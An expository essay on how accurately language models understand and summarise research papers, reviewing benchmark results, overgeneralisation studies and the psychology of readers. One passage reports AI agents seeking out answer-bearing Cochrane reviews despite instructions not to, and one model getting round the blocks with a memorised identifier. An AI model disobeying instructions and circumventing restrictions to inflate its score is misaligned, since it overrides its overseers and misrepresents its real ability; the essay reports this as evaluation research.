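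The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves in only about 2 per cent of cases, a large improvement. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks.

The researchers also built an automatic test from a standard set of exam questions. When a model had answered a question correctly, it wrote related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers along with some deliberately spoiled versions. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked that answer wrong. Grades differed from the expected grades about 31 per cent of the time, and the reasoning models did no better than several of the others. Mancoridis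 and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model can also miss errors when grading. But a model may understand a concept and still miscount generations, so the figure could also be too high.

### Stating a fact and acting on it

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a much wider gap in a different kind of task. In October 2026, they tested three models on short stories in which a character doesn't know something, such as that an item in a grocery shop has a hidden defect. The models had to say what the character knew, predict what they would do, and judge whether the action was reasonable. Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time.

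Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. The model scored 28.9 per cent, so it usually chose the wrong answer, probably because it predicted what someone who knew about the defect would do. Saxena and colleagues found errors of this kind when they reviewed the models' failures.

Adding a reminder about the character's state of mind raised the model's score for predictions to 63.2 per cent. This closed about half of the gap between recognising and predicting, so its score without the reminder had understated what it could do, but the model still did only moderately better than a coin toss. Showing the model examples with answers raised its score for predictions to 66.0 per cent but lowered its score for judging actions from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

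Applying a fact does not always seem harder for a model than stating it, and the size of the gap seems to depend heavily on the questions. On another set of stories, where people's states of mind change from scene to scene, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 percentage points better on questions about the changes than on questions asking it to identify a state of mind. On a third set, the difference ranged from almost nothing to 8.5 points. All three models were small, with 7 to 20 billion weights, and Saxena and colleagues leave open whether leading models have the same problem.

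*TempoBench* (2025) includes larger models and comes closer to technical reading. It tests separately whether a model can follow a process and whether it can identify what caused a result. The leading models of the time simulated a process step by step with 75 to 96 per cent accuracy, but they did worse at identifying the conditions necessary for a result. Models without reasoning text found about 94 per cent of the necessary conditions, but roughly half of the conditions they listed were unnecessary. Reasoning models listed fewer unnecessary conditions but missed about half of the necessary ones. At most 66.1 per cent of the conditions any model listed were necessary.

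The equivalent mistake in the five-computer example would be to trace a change of leader correctly but give the wrong reason why no write was lost. A model that makes this mistake can describe the paper's procedure but can't reliably identify what would make it fail.

### Answering questions about research papers

The tests described so far use concepts and short scenarios, but *ELAIPBENCH* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, October 2025) tests models with 403 multiple-choice questions about 137 papers on artificial intelligence, which they are given in full. Most questions had two or three correct options out of four, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all of them and nothing else. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, answered 39.95 per cent correctly, compared with 48.14 per cent for people.

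Both figures depend on how the team selected the questions. The annotators, all of whom had published research, first tried each question on three small models. If any model answered correctly, the annotator had to make the question harder. About two thirds failed this check at first, so the final set is much harder than a typical set of questions about papers.

A second annotator then checked that quoted passages from the paper were enough to reach the official answer. A third tried to answer the question from the paper alone. Questions this person answered correctly within 20 minutes counted as easy, those answered correctly but more slowly as moderate, and those answered wrongly as hard. The human score is the share of questions that were easy or moderate, 194 out of 403, and is based on one person's attempt at each question. Only 85 questions, or 21 per cent, were easy.

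| Difficulty | Questions | Human | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 85 | 100% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Moderate | 109 | 100% | 78.9% | 74.3% |
| Hard | 209 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All | 403 | 48.1% | 40.0% | 38.7% |

By definition, people score 100 per cent on the easy and moderate questions and zero on the hard ones, so the table can't show that people outperform models at any level of difficulty.

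Difficulty alone can't explain why the models scored so far below chance on the hard questions. No model got more than two of the 209 right, but random guessing should produce at least 21 correct answers. If a question has two or three correct options out of four, there are ten possible answers, so a guess is right one time in ten. If only one option is correct, a guess is right one time in four.

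The wrong options, which the writers designed to mislead, may have fooled all the models. But the easy and moderate questions had gone through the same process, and DeepSeek-V3 got 82 per cent of those right. Another possibility is that some of the official answers are wrong. A competent person and a competent model would both miss such a question, and it would then count as hard. The second annotator should have caught many of these errors, but earned a bonus for arriving at the official answer. At least one published sample looks doubtful. The question is which approach best deals with flawed search results, and the official answers include both a method that resolves conflicts between sources and one that doesn't try to integrate them.

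Until someone rechecks the hard questions, the easy and moderate ones are the better guide. DeepSeek-V3 missed 18 per cent of these and GPT-5 missed 21 per cent. Leaving out the hard questions may make these error rates too low, since some of those questions are presumably sound and difficult. The early filter may have the opposite effect, because it removed questions that even small models could answer.

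Dai and colleagues also found that reasoning text usually lowered scores. In more than half of the wrong answers they examined, a model had first reached the correct answer and then rejected it, as sometimes happened in Wang and Zhu's experiments. One model correctly identified a threshold as a setting chosen by the researchers, then rejected that answer because they had kept the threshold fixed. But Dai's team limited output to 4,096 tokens, and a reasoning model that reached the limit before finishing would have given no answer. This may partly explain why QwQ-32B, which wrote the longest reasoning text, scored under 10 per cent. Reasoning did raise GPT-5's score on questions with a single correct option, from 32 to 47 per cent.

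Open-ended questions avoid some of the problems of multiple choice. *RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that peer reviewers asked about papers' methods and results, with the authors' replies as reference answers. It includes only questions that the final version of the paper answers. Two language models rated each answer for correctness and completeness. In January 2026, GPT-5 came first with a combined score of 68.2 out of 100 on 200 papers from 2024. This score is an average rating, not the percentage of questions answered correctly.

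GPT-5 also appears to have been one of the two judges, which may have helped it. The judges' scores matched human raters' preferences between pairs of answers only moderately well. There is no human score for comparison.

GPT-5's score fell to 57.1 when it received images of the pages instead of their text, so the format of a paper can matter. Chen and colleagues also report a much lower figure, 37.46, which is the 68.2 multiplied by a rating for conciseness. This figure penalises long-winded answers but adds little information about comprehension. Models generally did better on questions about what a concept means than on questions about why an experiment turned out as it did.

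*PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to seven fields, including physics, medicine and economics. Models had to caption a figure, write a paragraph interpreting a result, answer questions that drew on several sources, and respond to reviewers' criticisms. In April 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged between 2.3 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, depending on the task. These scores are low but hard to interpret, because a language model graded the answers and figure captions were compared with the original ones, though a good caption may emphasise something else. When the researchers supplied the outside sources for the questions that needed them, Gemini's average rose from 2.99 to 3.75, so much of its difficulty was in finding the material.

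### Looking up a conclusion and working it out

A model can state a paper's conclusion correctly in a summary by copying it from the abstract. Something similar happened on a larger scale in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI agents. These are models that can search the web and take many steps on their own. The test questions came from Cochrane reviews, which collect the studies on a medical question, weigh their quality and draw a conclusion. An agent had to answer a review's question in a paragraph.

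A language model then broke down the agent's paragraph and the published conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports six of ten facts and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of facts in the published conclusion that the agent's answer covers. The two combine into one score,

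F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high.

The researchers used 268 reviews published too recently for any of the original eight systems to have seen them in training. With unrestricted web access, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508. But search records showed that the agents were looking for the Cochrane reviews themselves. Jung writes in a June 2026 blog post that they did so even when instructed not to. The team then blocked Cochrane pages and anything published after the review in question. Every system's score fell, and the best agent's dropped to 0.337. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the team tested later, got round the initial blocks by requesting a review from a public database with an identifier it had memorised.

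If an agent reaches the correct conclusion by looking up a careful published review, we learn little about whether it could weigh the evidence itself. GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 with no web access and 0.300 when it could search for studies but not for the review. Looking up the review is still sensible for someone who only wants the answer, and probably better than relying on the agent's own synthesis.

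The agents made most of their errors after finding their sources. Of 20 search records that Jung and colleagues examined closely, 18 contained failures of synthesis, such as overstating "very uncertain" evidence or inventing the size of an effect. Only six contained errors in finding or choosing sources. Consumer products made similar errors even though they could access the published reviews. At least one claim contradicted the review in 51 per cent of answers from OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, and in 56 per cent of Google's AI Overviews.

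A true statement that the review doesn't mention lowers precision, and a correct but short answer has low recall, so a score of 0.337 does not mean that two thirds of the answers were wrong. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the team submitted them as answers, but a second group of experts working independently would probably score lower. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on only 69 per cent of them. The task is also harder than reading one paper, because the agent has to find and reconcile many papers.

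### Newer models and proofs of open theorems

Of these tests, only the one based on Cochrane reviews has published scores for models from the second half of 2026. In Jung and colleagues' autumn update to their paper, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked, above the 0.337 from June. No model scored above 0.49 on precision, recall or F1 under those conditions. The live SciConBench dashboard adds new questions every month and tracks models on a fixed set, so progress should remain visible.

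The other figures come from older models. The potemkin rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. The newest models scored on research papers are from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no one appears to have rerun those tests with the leading models of late 2026. The theory-of-mind results are recent, but they come from small models, some of which date from 2024.

AI systems have proved conjectures open for decades, and computer proof checkers have confirmed proofs of this kind. Such a proof has to apply definitions to cases nobody has worked through, and a single misused concept can invalidate it. These results refute any general claim that models can describe ideas but not use them. They also make it unlikely that the leading models would still fail 40 per cent of the potemkin study's generating and editing tasks.

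However, the proofs that language models have found don't show how often their summaries are wrong. People hear about the successful proofs, and a system searching for a proof can make many attempts and discard those that a checker rejects. Someone who asks for a summary usually gets one attempt, without a checker, and often from a cheaper model that writes less reasoning text. A paper's unusual point may also be easier to miss than a hard problem the model has been told to solve, because the request doesn't point to it.

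GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 missed roughly one in five of the questions an expert could answer, which is probably the most useful starting figure for a single paper supplied as text. The questions were harder than usual, and today's leading models should do better, though nobody has measured by how much. A small or older model could easily do worse, especially on questions about why a result holds.

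## Checking the summary against the paper

A model can only summarise the text it received, so the first step is to find out what that text was. If the summary leaves out a condition given only in the paper's fourth section, the model may have had the full paper and omitted the condition, or it may have received only the abstract.

### What the model read

A model may summarize a paper without having all of it, though people who ask for a summary usually assume it has the full text. It may have only the abstract, or a few passages that a search tool selected because they resembled the request. Some web tools have a smaller model condense a page first and pass only the condensed version to the main model. If the user names a well-known paper without attaching it, the model may write from memory. The summaries can look much the same in all these cases.

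Models that search the web often cite documents they have not opened. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked this for two models that each wrote 65 research reports with citations. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 per cent of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent of 1,458. In about two thirds of its reports, each model opened none of the pages it cited. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than a typical abstract. A citation is therefore not evidence that the model read the document, though these reports answered broad questions from many sources, so the figures don't apply when someone attaches a single paper.

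The simplest precaution is to attach the file or paste in the text, and switch off web search. If the software logs the model's steps, the log may show whether the model opened the paper or only the page with the abstract. Asking the model what it read is less reliable, because it can generate a plausible answer even if that answer is false.

A reader can test whether the model had the full paper by asking for a detail from deep inside it, such as a value from an appendix table, and looking it up. This is a better test than asking for a long quotation, because some web tools come with instructions to limit quotation, so a refusal proves little. A correct answer isn't conclusive, though. Some applications split a long file into pieces and retrieve only those that match the latest request, so the question may bring in a passage that was missing when the model wrote the summary. Asking for the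 detail and the summary in the same request reduces this problem.

### Equations, tables and figures

Even a complete file may reach the model damaged. A PDF mainly records where each character sits on the page, so the software that extracts the text has to reconstruct the lines, columns and tables. It can flatten a superscript, so that 0.95ⁿ becomes 0.95n, or run two columns of a table together. Charts often disappear, leaving only their captions.

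One text conversion of the preprint of *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, changed ChatGPT-4o's entry in the main results table from "65 (65%)" to "GE (GE9/ )" and kept only the charts' captions. A model that receives this text might leave the number out or supply a plausible one.

A single wrong symbol can matter more than a missing table. *Flexible Paxos* requires the two group sizes to add up to more than the number of computers. If a conversion turned ">" into "≥", groups of two and four would seem safe in a system of six computers, but a new leader could miss a write.

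Page images preserve the layout, but they don't always help. GPT-5 scored lower on RPC-Bench with images than with text. For a quick check, the reader can ask the model to write out the central equation, copy one row of the main table and say what the axes of the main figure measure, then compare the answers with the PDF. The reader should look at the figures in any case. MIT's course notes warn that someone who reads only a summary never sees them.

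### A test with an altered copy

Correct details in a summary of a well-known paper may come from the model's training data rather than from the file. A reader can check which by changing one number in a copy of the paper and asking for a summary that includes that number.

The number should be one the model can't guess or work out, such as the number of participants or a measured delay. In *Flexible Paxos*, the example with ten computers would be a poor choice, because a model that knows a write needs three computers can calculate that a change of leader needs eight, whatever the altered copy contains. The number should also come from the middle of the paper and appear only once, or the reader has to change every occurrence. The new value should be plausible and fit the rest of the text. The test needs a new conversation, with web search and any memory of earlier conversations switched off.

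| Number in the summary | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The altered one | The passage reached the model, and the model used it |
| The published one | The model relied on memory, found another copy, or corrected an apparent misprint |
| Both, with a note that they conflict | The model had the passage and also knew the published number |
| Neither | The passage never reached the model, or the model had it and still omitted or misreported the number |

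A summary that gives the altered number is the clearest result, but it is evidence about only one passage. A model may copy from the paper in one place and rely on memory in another, so a careful reader might change two or three numbers in different sections. A summary that gives the published number is harder to interpret, because the model may have read the passage closely and corrected what it took for a misprint. Asking it to quote the sentence with the number will often show whether it did.

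*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a test that uses pairs of documents, identical except for one invented name, number or date, and asks the model the same question about each. If the answer changes to match the document, it can't have come from memory and is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The researchers also edited passages to contradict facts the model had already learned, and counted how often it gave the edited value rather than the original. They were testing adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that store a document, but the design works equally well when the model reads the document in its prompt. Someone checking a summary can use the same design by making two altered copies of the paper.

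*MemoReason* (2026) builds true and fictitious versions of a document from one template, so the structure and the logic of the questions stay the same. Models did worse on the fictitious versions. This suggests that memory helps them with familiar material, so good summaries of famous papers are a poor guide to how a model will handle an obscure one.

After the test, the reader should delete the altered copies and ask for the real summary in a new conversation, so that the false number doesn't end up in anyone's notes.

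### Comparing the claims one by one

Comparing a summary with the paper is slow but simple. The reader splits the summary into single claims, finds the passage in the paper that supports each one, and compares the two for scope, numbers, conditions and limitations. The reader also needs to check that the summary includes how the paper differs from earlier work, because a summary can leave this out even when every claim in it is correct.

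The sample summary of *Flexible Paxos* contains about six claims. One is that the method lowers latency and raises throughput "in steady state", meaning while the same leader stays in place. Without those three words, the summary would imply that changing leaders also becomes faster, but a new leader now has to wait for four replies instead of three. The numbers 5, 2 and 4 match the rule, and the summary includes the condition that a smaller write group requires a larger group for changing leaders.

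The summary does worse on limitations. It mentions a trade-off between performance and fault tolerance, but not that the system can't elect a new leader once two of the five computers have failed. It also only outlines how the paper departs from earlier work. A reader learns that Lamport's requirements were stricter than necessary, but not which overlap the system can do without. The quickest way to find such a departure is usually to read the part of the introduction that contrasts the paper with earlier research.

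Claims that combine several results need extra care, because the sources may support each result but not the combination. Singha Roy and colleagues found a claim in one report that three techniques for running models more efficiently would together keep very large models fast. The sources showed that each technique could save computation in particular settings, but nobody had tested them together.

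Sometimes a claim in the summary has no support in the paper. The model may have invented it, or may have added correct background from elsewhere. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, saw the same pattern in summaries of scientific papers that people had written for a general audience. These summaries scored below the average for models when checkers accepted only the paper as evidence, but their scores recovered when checkers also consulted outside sources. A reader who finds such a claim should look for another source and not cite the paper for it.

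### Which omissions count

Every summary leaves things out, so not every omission is a fault. A sensible rule from MIT's course notes is to count an omission as a fault only if restoring the detail would change what the reader concludes or does next. According to the notes, missing limitations usually count and missing implementation details usually don't.

By this rule, the sample summary has two faults. It omits that two failures prevent the election of a new leader, and an engineer who learned this might keep the majority scheme. It also omits the overlap rule, and an engineer who didn't know it might choose groups of two and three and lose data. The paper's example with ten computers is missing too, but including it wouldn't change the engineer's choice.

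Whether an omission matters depends on the reader. The exact dose in a drug trial may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a treatment looks promising, but it matters a great deal to someone planning the next trial. It therefore helps to write down how the summary will be used before comparing it with the paper. Otherwise it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the summary left out was unimportant.

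A reader also can't apply the rule to a detail they have never seen, so the notes tell students to skim the full paper, including the figures, before they judge the summary. Skimming takes up some of the time the summary was supposed to save, but it is still much quicker than reading. The rule applies only to omissions. A wrong number is an error even if nobody would act on it, and it is a reason to check the other numbers more carefully.

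### A claim that loses its limits

The most common fault may be a claim broader than the paper's own. Peters and Chin-Yee give an example from a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, in young people with type 2 diabetes. The researchers concluded that a weekly dose of either 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, whether or not the patients were also taking metformin or basal insulin. They added that the drug had no effect on body mass index.

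The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B describes dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. It keeps the patient group but omits the dose, the placebo, the 26-week period and the result for BMI. The trial's conclusion doesn't mention safety, so a reader would have to look elsewhere in the article for support for the word "safe".

Some of these losses matter more than others. "Effective" could suggest that the drug did better than other treatments, but the trial compared it with a placebo. A doctor who hoped it would also help a patient lose weight would need the BMI result. The trial's length matters because patients may take a diabetes drug for years. The summary could probably leave out the exact dose. An accurate version, only five words longer than the model's claim, might read: "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide controlled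 blood sugar better than placebo in youths with type 2 diabetes but did not affect BMI."

### How often summaries broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them summaries of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. Two experts recorded whether the conclusions of each text contained any of three kinds of generalisation:

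- A generic drops the quantity and makes a claim about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense claim turns what happened in a study into what happens in general. A sentence that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats became one that it "does not" increase them.
- An action-guiding claim turns a finding into advice. One abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach.

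A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them independently, and the agreement was good.

The team tried three prompts. The simple one only asked for a summary, the systematic one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The models' summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained these numbers:

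| Model | Simple | Systematic | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of such a conclusion (odds ratio 1.90). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they didn't test that explanation, and they tried only one wording of the request. The result is a good reason not to rely on a general request for accuracy, but other instructions may still help.

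Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how many generalised conclusions they contained. Claude 2's summaries had 19, and the originals had 20. The evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't overgeneralise is weaker than "not significant" suggests, because with the simple prompt its summaries had 40, twice as many as the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's summaries had 41, and Peters and Chin-Yee counted that difference as significant.

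For the full articles, they compared summaries by three GPT and DeepSeek models with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 30 of 100 expert summaries had such a conclusion, the odds would be 30 to 70, and odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68 of 100 model summaries had one. That is a little more than twice as many, which is still a large difference. The experts were writing for other experts, though, and a university press office might have overgeneralised more often.

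The study measured how claims were worded, not whether the evidence justified them. It counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralisation, even though many readers would take the two to mean the same thing. Under MIT's rule, many of these changes would not matter. The figures are best read as the share of summaries with at least one claim worth checking against the paper.

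Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, also helped. At zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower than at 0.7. Many chat applications don't let users change this setting.

### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models from 2026. In the closest counterpart, Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems in October 2026 for "smoothing", in which a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each conclusion in a report, one model searched the cited documents for support and another searched for exceptions and contrary results. A judge model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

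On the largest set of questions, about 27 to 29 per cent of conclusions from the two GPT models scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially misleading. The share was 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93 per cent for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had done better than the GPT models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The two studies' tasks and measures differ too much to show that the ranking has reversed, but advice to prefer one company's models for summaries can go out of date.

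These percentages also depend on a strict judge. A person who rated some of the same conclusions agreed with 62 per cent of the judge's scores of 3 or more. Two people who rated the same conclusions gave identical scores only 58 per cent of the time, so part of the disagreement with the judge comes from the task itself.

The most useful result for someone requesting a summary comes from an experiment with two of the models. The researchers gave them the full text of the documents they had cited, instructions to keep their claims in line with the evidence, or both. The figures are the percentages of conclusions that scored 3 or more:

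| | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full text | 23 | 51 |
| Full text and instructions | 12 | 25 |

Instructions worked best when the model had the text it needed to follow them. This may partly explain why they helped here when Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt didn't, though the models in that study already had the texts they were summarising. The wording may matter more, because an instruction to match each claim to its evidence gives a model a specific task, while "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, so it seems wise to ask for the summary first and the verdict later.

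Liu and colleagues compared human-written summaries with those of five models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The documents ranged from scientific papers to European laws. Raters who didn't know who wrote each summary scored the human ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for accuracy to the source and informativeness, but considered the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. The differences are modest, but a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could prefer the less accurate one.

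### Clinical trials and press summaries

Models also add unsupported claims when the prompt forbids it. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models summarise the registry records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. The prompts told the models to use only the record and to say when information was missing. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (none), the summaries averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims, their lowest score. The next lowest was 2.29, for factual accuracy.

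These scores cover only 51 summaries and come from a single annotator, so they depend heavily on one person's standards. The records also had only seven fields each, so a claim could be true, and even appear in the published article, but still count as unsupported. Williams cites an earlier study in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from medical summaries and found hallucinations in only 1.47 per cent. The two results are hard to compare, but they differ enough that neither should be taken as a general error rate.

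Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small program that estimates whether a text supports a given sentence. The program's scores had essentially no correlation with the annotator's scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). With so few summaries and one annotator, this can't rule out a weak relationship, but it gives no reason to replace comparison by hand with this kind of program.

The press team at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal *Science*, spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write the summaries the team sends to reporters. The test began around the end of 2023. Eisenstadt (2025), who led it, reported in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that the tool did not meet the team's standards. Eisenstadt explained in Grammar Girl's *What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the team used about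 64 papers and three prompts, which barely changed during the test. The average scores were between 2 and 3 out of 5.

The writers who scored each summary had already written their own about the same paper, and they knew which was which. They also had an obvious interest in the result. Eisenstadt defended using them as judges in The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025), saying that someone who hasn't read the paper won't notice that a summary fails to mention the sample size or that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to choose judges who have read the papers, but they could have been independent. The scores covered how compelling a summary was and whether it would fit the team's press package, so they don't measure accuracy. The team also didn't test any reasoning models.

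The individual errors are more informative than the scores. One paper reported a correlation between childhood body mass index and the risk of schizophrenia, but ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". Eisenstadt said that an editor would have to go back to the paper's methods to catch this error. Another summary was so inaccurate that a writer asked whether the model had been given the right paper, so it makes sense to check what text the model received before looking for subtler errors.

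### Accuracy by restating

Eisenstadt distinguishes between transcribing a study (restating it) and translating it (explaining what it means and where it fits). She thinks ChatGPT could only transcribe studies. It did best on review articles, and she suspects this was because their authors had already done the explaining.

Newer models can do more than restate a paper, but they don't have to in order to write a summary. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five open models for very short summaries of more than 35,000 biomedical abstracts and compared them with summaries by researchers. On average, 33 to 40 per cent of the words in the models' summaries were not in the abstract, compared with 46 per cent in the researchers' summaries. This suggests that the models kept closer to the source, though the difference is not enormous and the models had reasoning text switched off.

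Staying close to the source is a good way for a model to pass a claim-by-claim check. The paper already states the scope, conditions and limitations of its claims, and a model that copies them carefully will get them right. A summary that passes is accurate to the source, and a reader can cite its claims with some confidence. But the model may have passed by restating the paper, without being able to apply the argument to a new case or find an error in it.

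## How a reader's own knowledge fills the gaps

A reader's impression of a summary includes whatever they added while reading it. An engineer can finish the sample summary of *Flexible Paxos* with a clear idea of why groups of two and four are safe, although the summary never explains it. If she then credits the model with the explanation, checking the summary against the paper claim by claim won't reveal her mistake, because every sentence in the summary is true.

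### How readers connect sentences

Writers leave out much of what readers can infer, and readers fill it in quickly, usually without noticing. Susan Haviland and Herbert Clark measured how long this takes in *What's New?* (1974). People in their experiment read pairs of sentences and pressed a button when they had understood the second one. They took about a fifth of a second longer to understand "The beer was warm" when the first sentence mentioned only picnic supplies than when it mentioned beer. In the first case, they had to infer that the picnic supplies included beer. Psychologists call this a bridging inference because it connects two sentences that the text leaves unconnected.

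People soon lose track of what they inferred. In *Sentence Memory* (1972), John Bransford, Richard Barclay and Jeffery Franks told some listeners that three turtles rested on a log and a fish swam beneath them. Later, the listeners often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath the log, which follows from the sentence but isn't in it. Listeners who were told that the turtles were beside the log, which doesn't imply that the fish swam under it, were less likely to make the mistake.

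Readers also assume that a writer had reasons. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people interpret a remark by assuming the speaker is trying to be truthful, relevant and as informative as necessary. According to the sample summary, the paper treats replication and leader election separately, "so" a system can use groups of two and four. A cooperative reader will assume that the writer knew why these numbers work and left out the reason to save space. This is usually a safe assumption about a human expert. A model may write "so" because it has worked out the reason, because it is condensing a passage of the paper, or because abstracts often have a "so" at this point, and the reader can't tell which from the word alone.

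### Ease of reading and the feeling of understanding

People can't directly observe how well they have understood a text, so they rely on signs such as how easily they read it. In *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982), Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein showed how misleading these signs can be. Their participants read short texts, some of which contained two contradictory statements, and rated how well they had understood them. Participants had been told to look for contradictions, but they often missed one and still rated their comprehension as high. A missing step is presumably even harder to notice than a contradiction, because it leaves no conflicting statements on the page.

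Trying to explain something can correct a false impression of understanding it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. After explaining in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings barely fell when people had to explain a procedure, such as how to bake biscuits, or retell the plot of a film. Rozenblit and Keil called the overconfidence about mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth.

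One cause they suggest is that people mistake familiarity with a device's visible parts for knowledge of how the parts work together. The sample summary could have the same effect, because it names the parts (replication, leader election and two sizes of quorum) but leaves out the rule that connects them.

Text written by a model can strengthen the feeling of understanding. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of what had influenced various AI systems' decisions. Each participant saw charts both with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust in the AI systems by 0.26 points. Ratings rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether the participants had actually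 understood the charts. The explanations may well have helped, but text that was only easy to read would probably also have raised these ratings.

### What experts add and novices miss

Suppose an engineer who works on replicated databases reads the sample summary. Within a second or two, she fills in the missing overlap rule herself, and the reason it protects earlier writes. Afterwards she is likely to remember the summary as a good explanation, much as Bransford's listeners remembered a fish under the log.

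Experts can also fill a gap with the wrong step. Textbook schemes for replicated files often require every group that answers a read to overlap with every write group, and any two write groups to overlap. Write groups of two out of five computers break the second requirement. An expert applying this scheme might decide that the model had got the number wrong. Another might recall only the requirement about reads and notice nothing unusual. Neither would learn from the summary that *Flexible Paxos* doesn't need write groups to overlap.

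A student new to the subject can't supply the missing step and may not notice that it's missing. He may think two and four are arbitrary settings. If he does look for a rule, he might conclude that a leader group has to be twice the size of a write group, which fits the only example in the summary. In a system of seven computers with write groups of two, his rule would give leader groups of four, but the system needs leader groups of six. Five computers are outside any given write group, so a new leader could consult four of those and miss the write.

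Gaps in a text can help some readers. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave students versions of a text about heart disease that differed in how fully they spelled out the connections between ideas. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the fuller versions. Those who knew more did better on inference questions after reading a version with gaps, probably because they had to work out the connections themselves. The engineer may likewise learn something by repairing the sample summary, but what she works out is evidence of her own understanding, not the model's.

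### From a good summary to trust in the model

Experienced readers draw conclusions about a writer's understanding from prose alone. For *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. They read abstracts of machine learning papers in three versions: one written by researchers, one edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from 2024), and one written by the same model from the rest of the paper.

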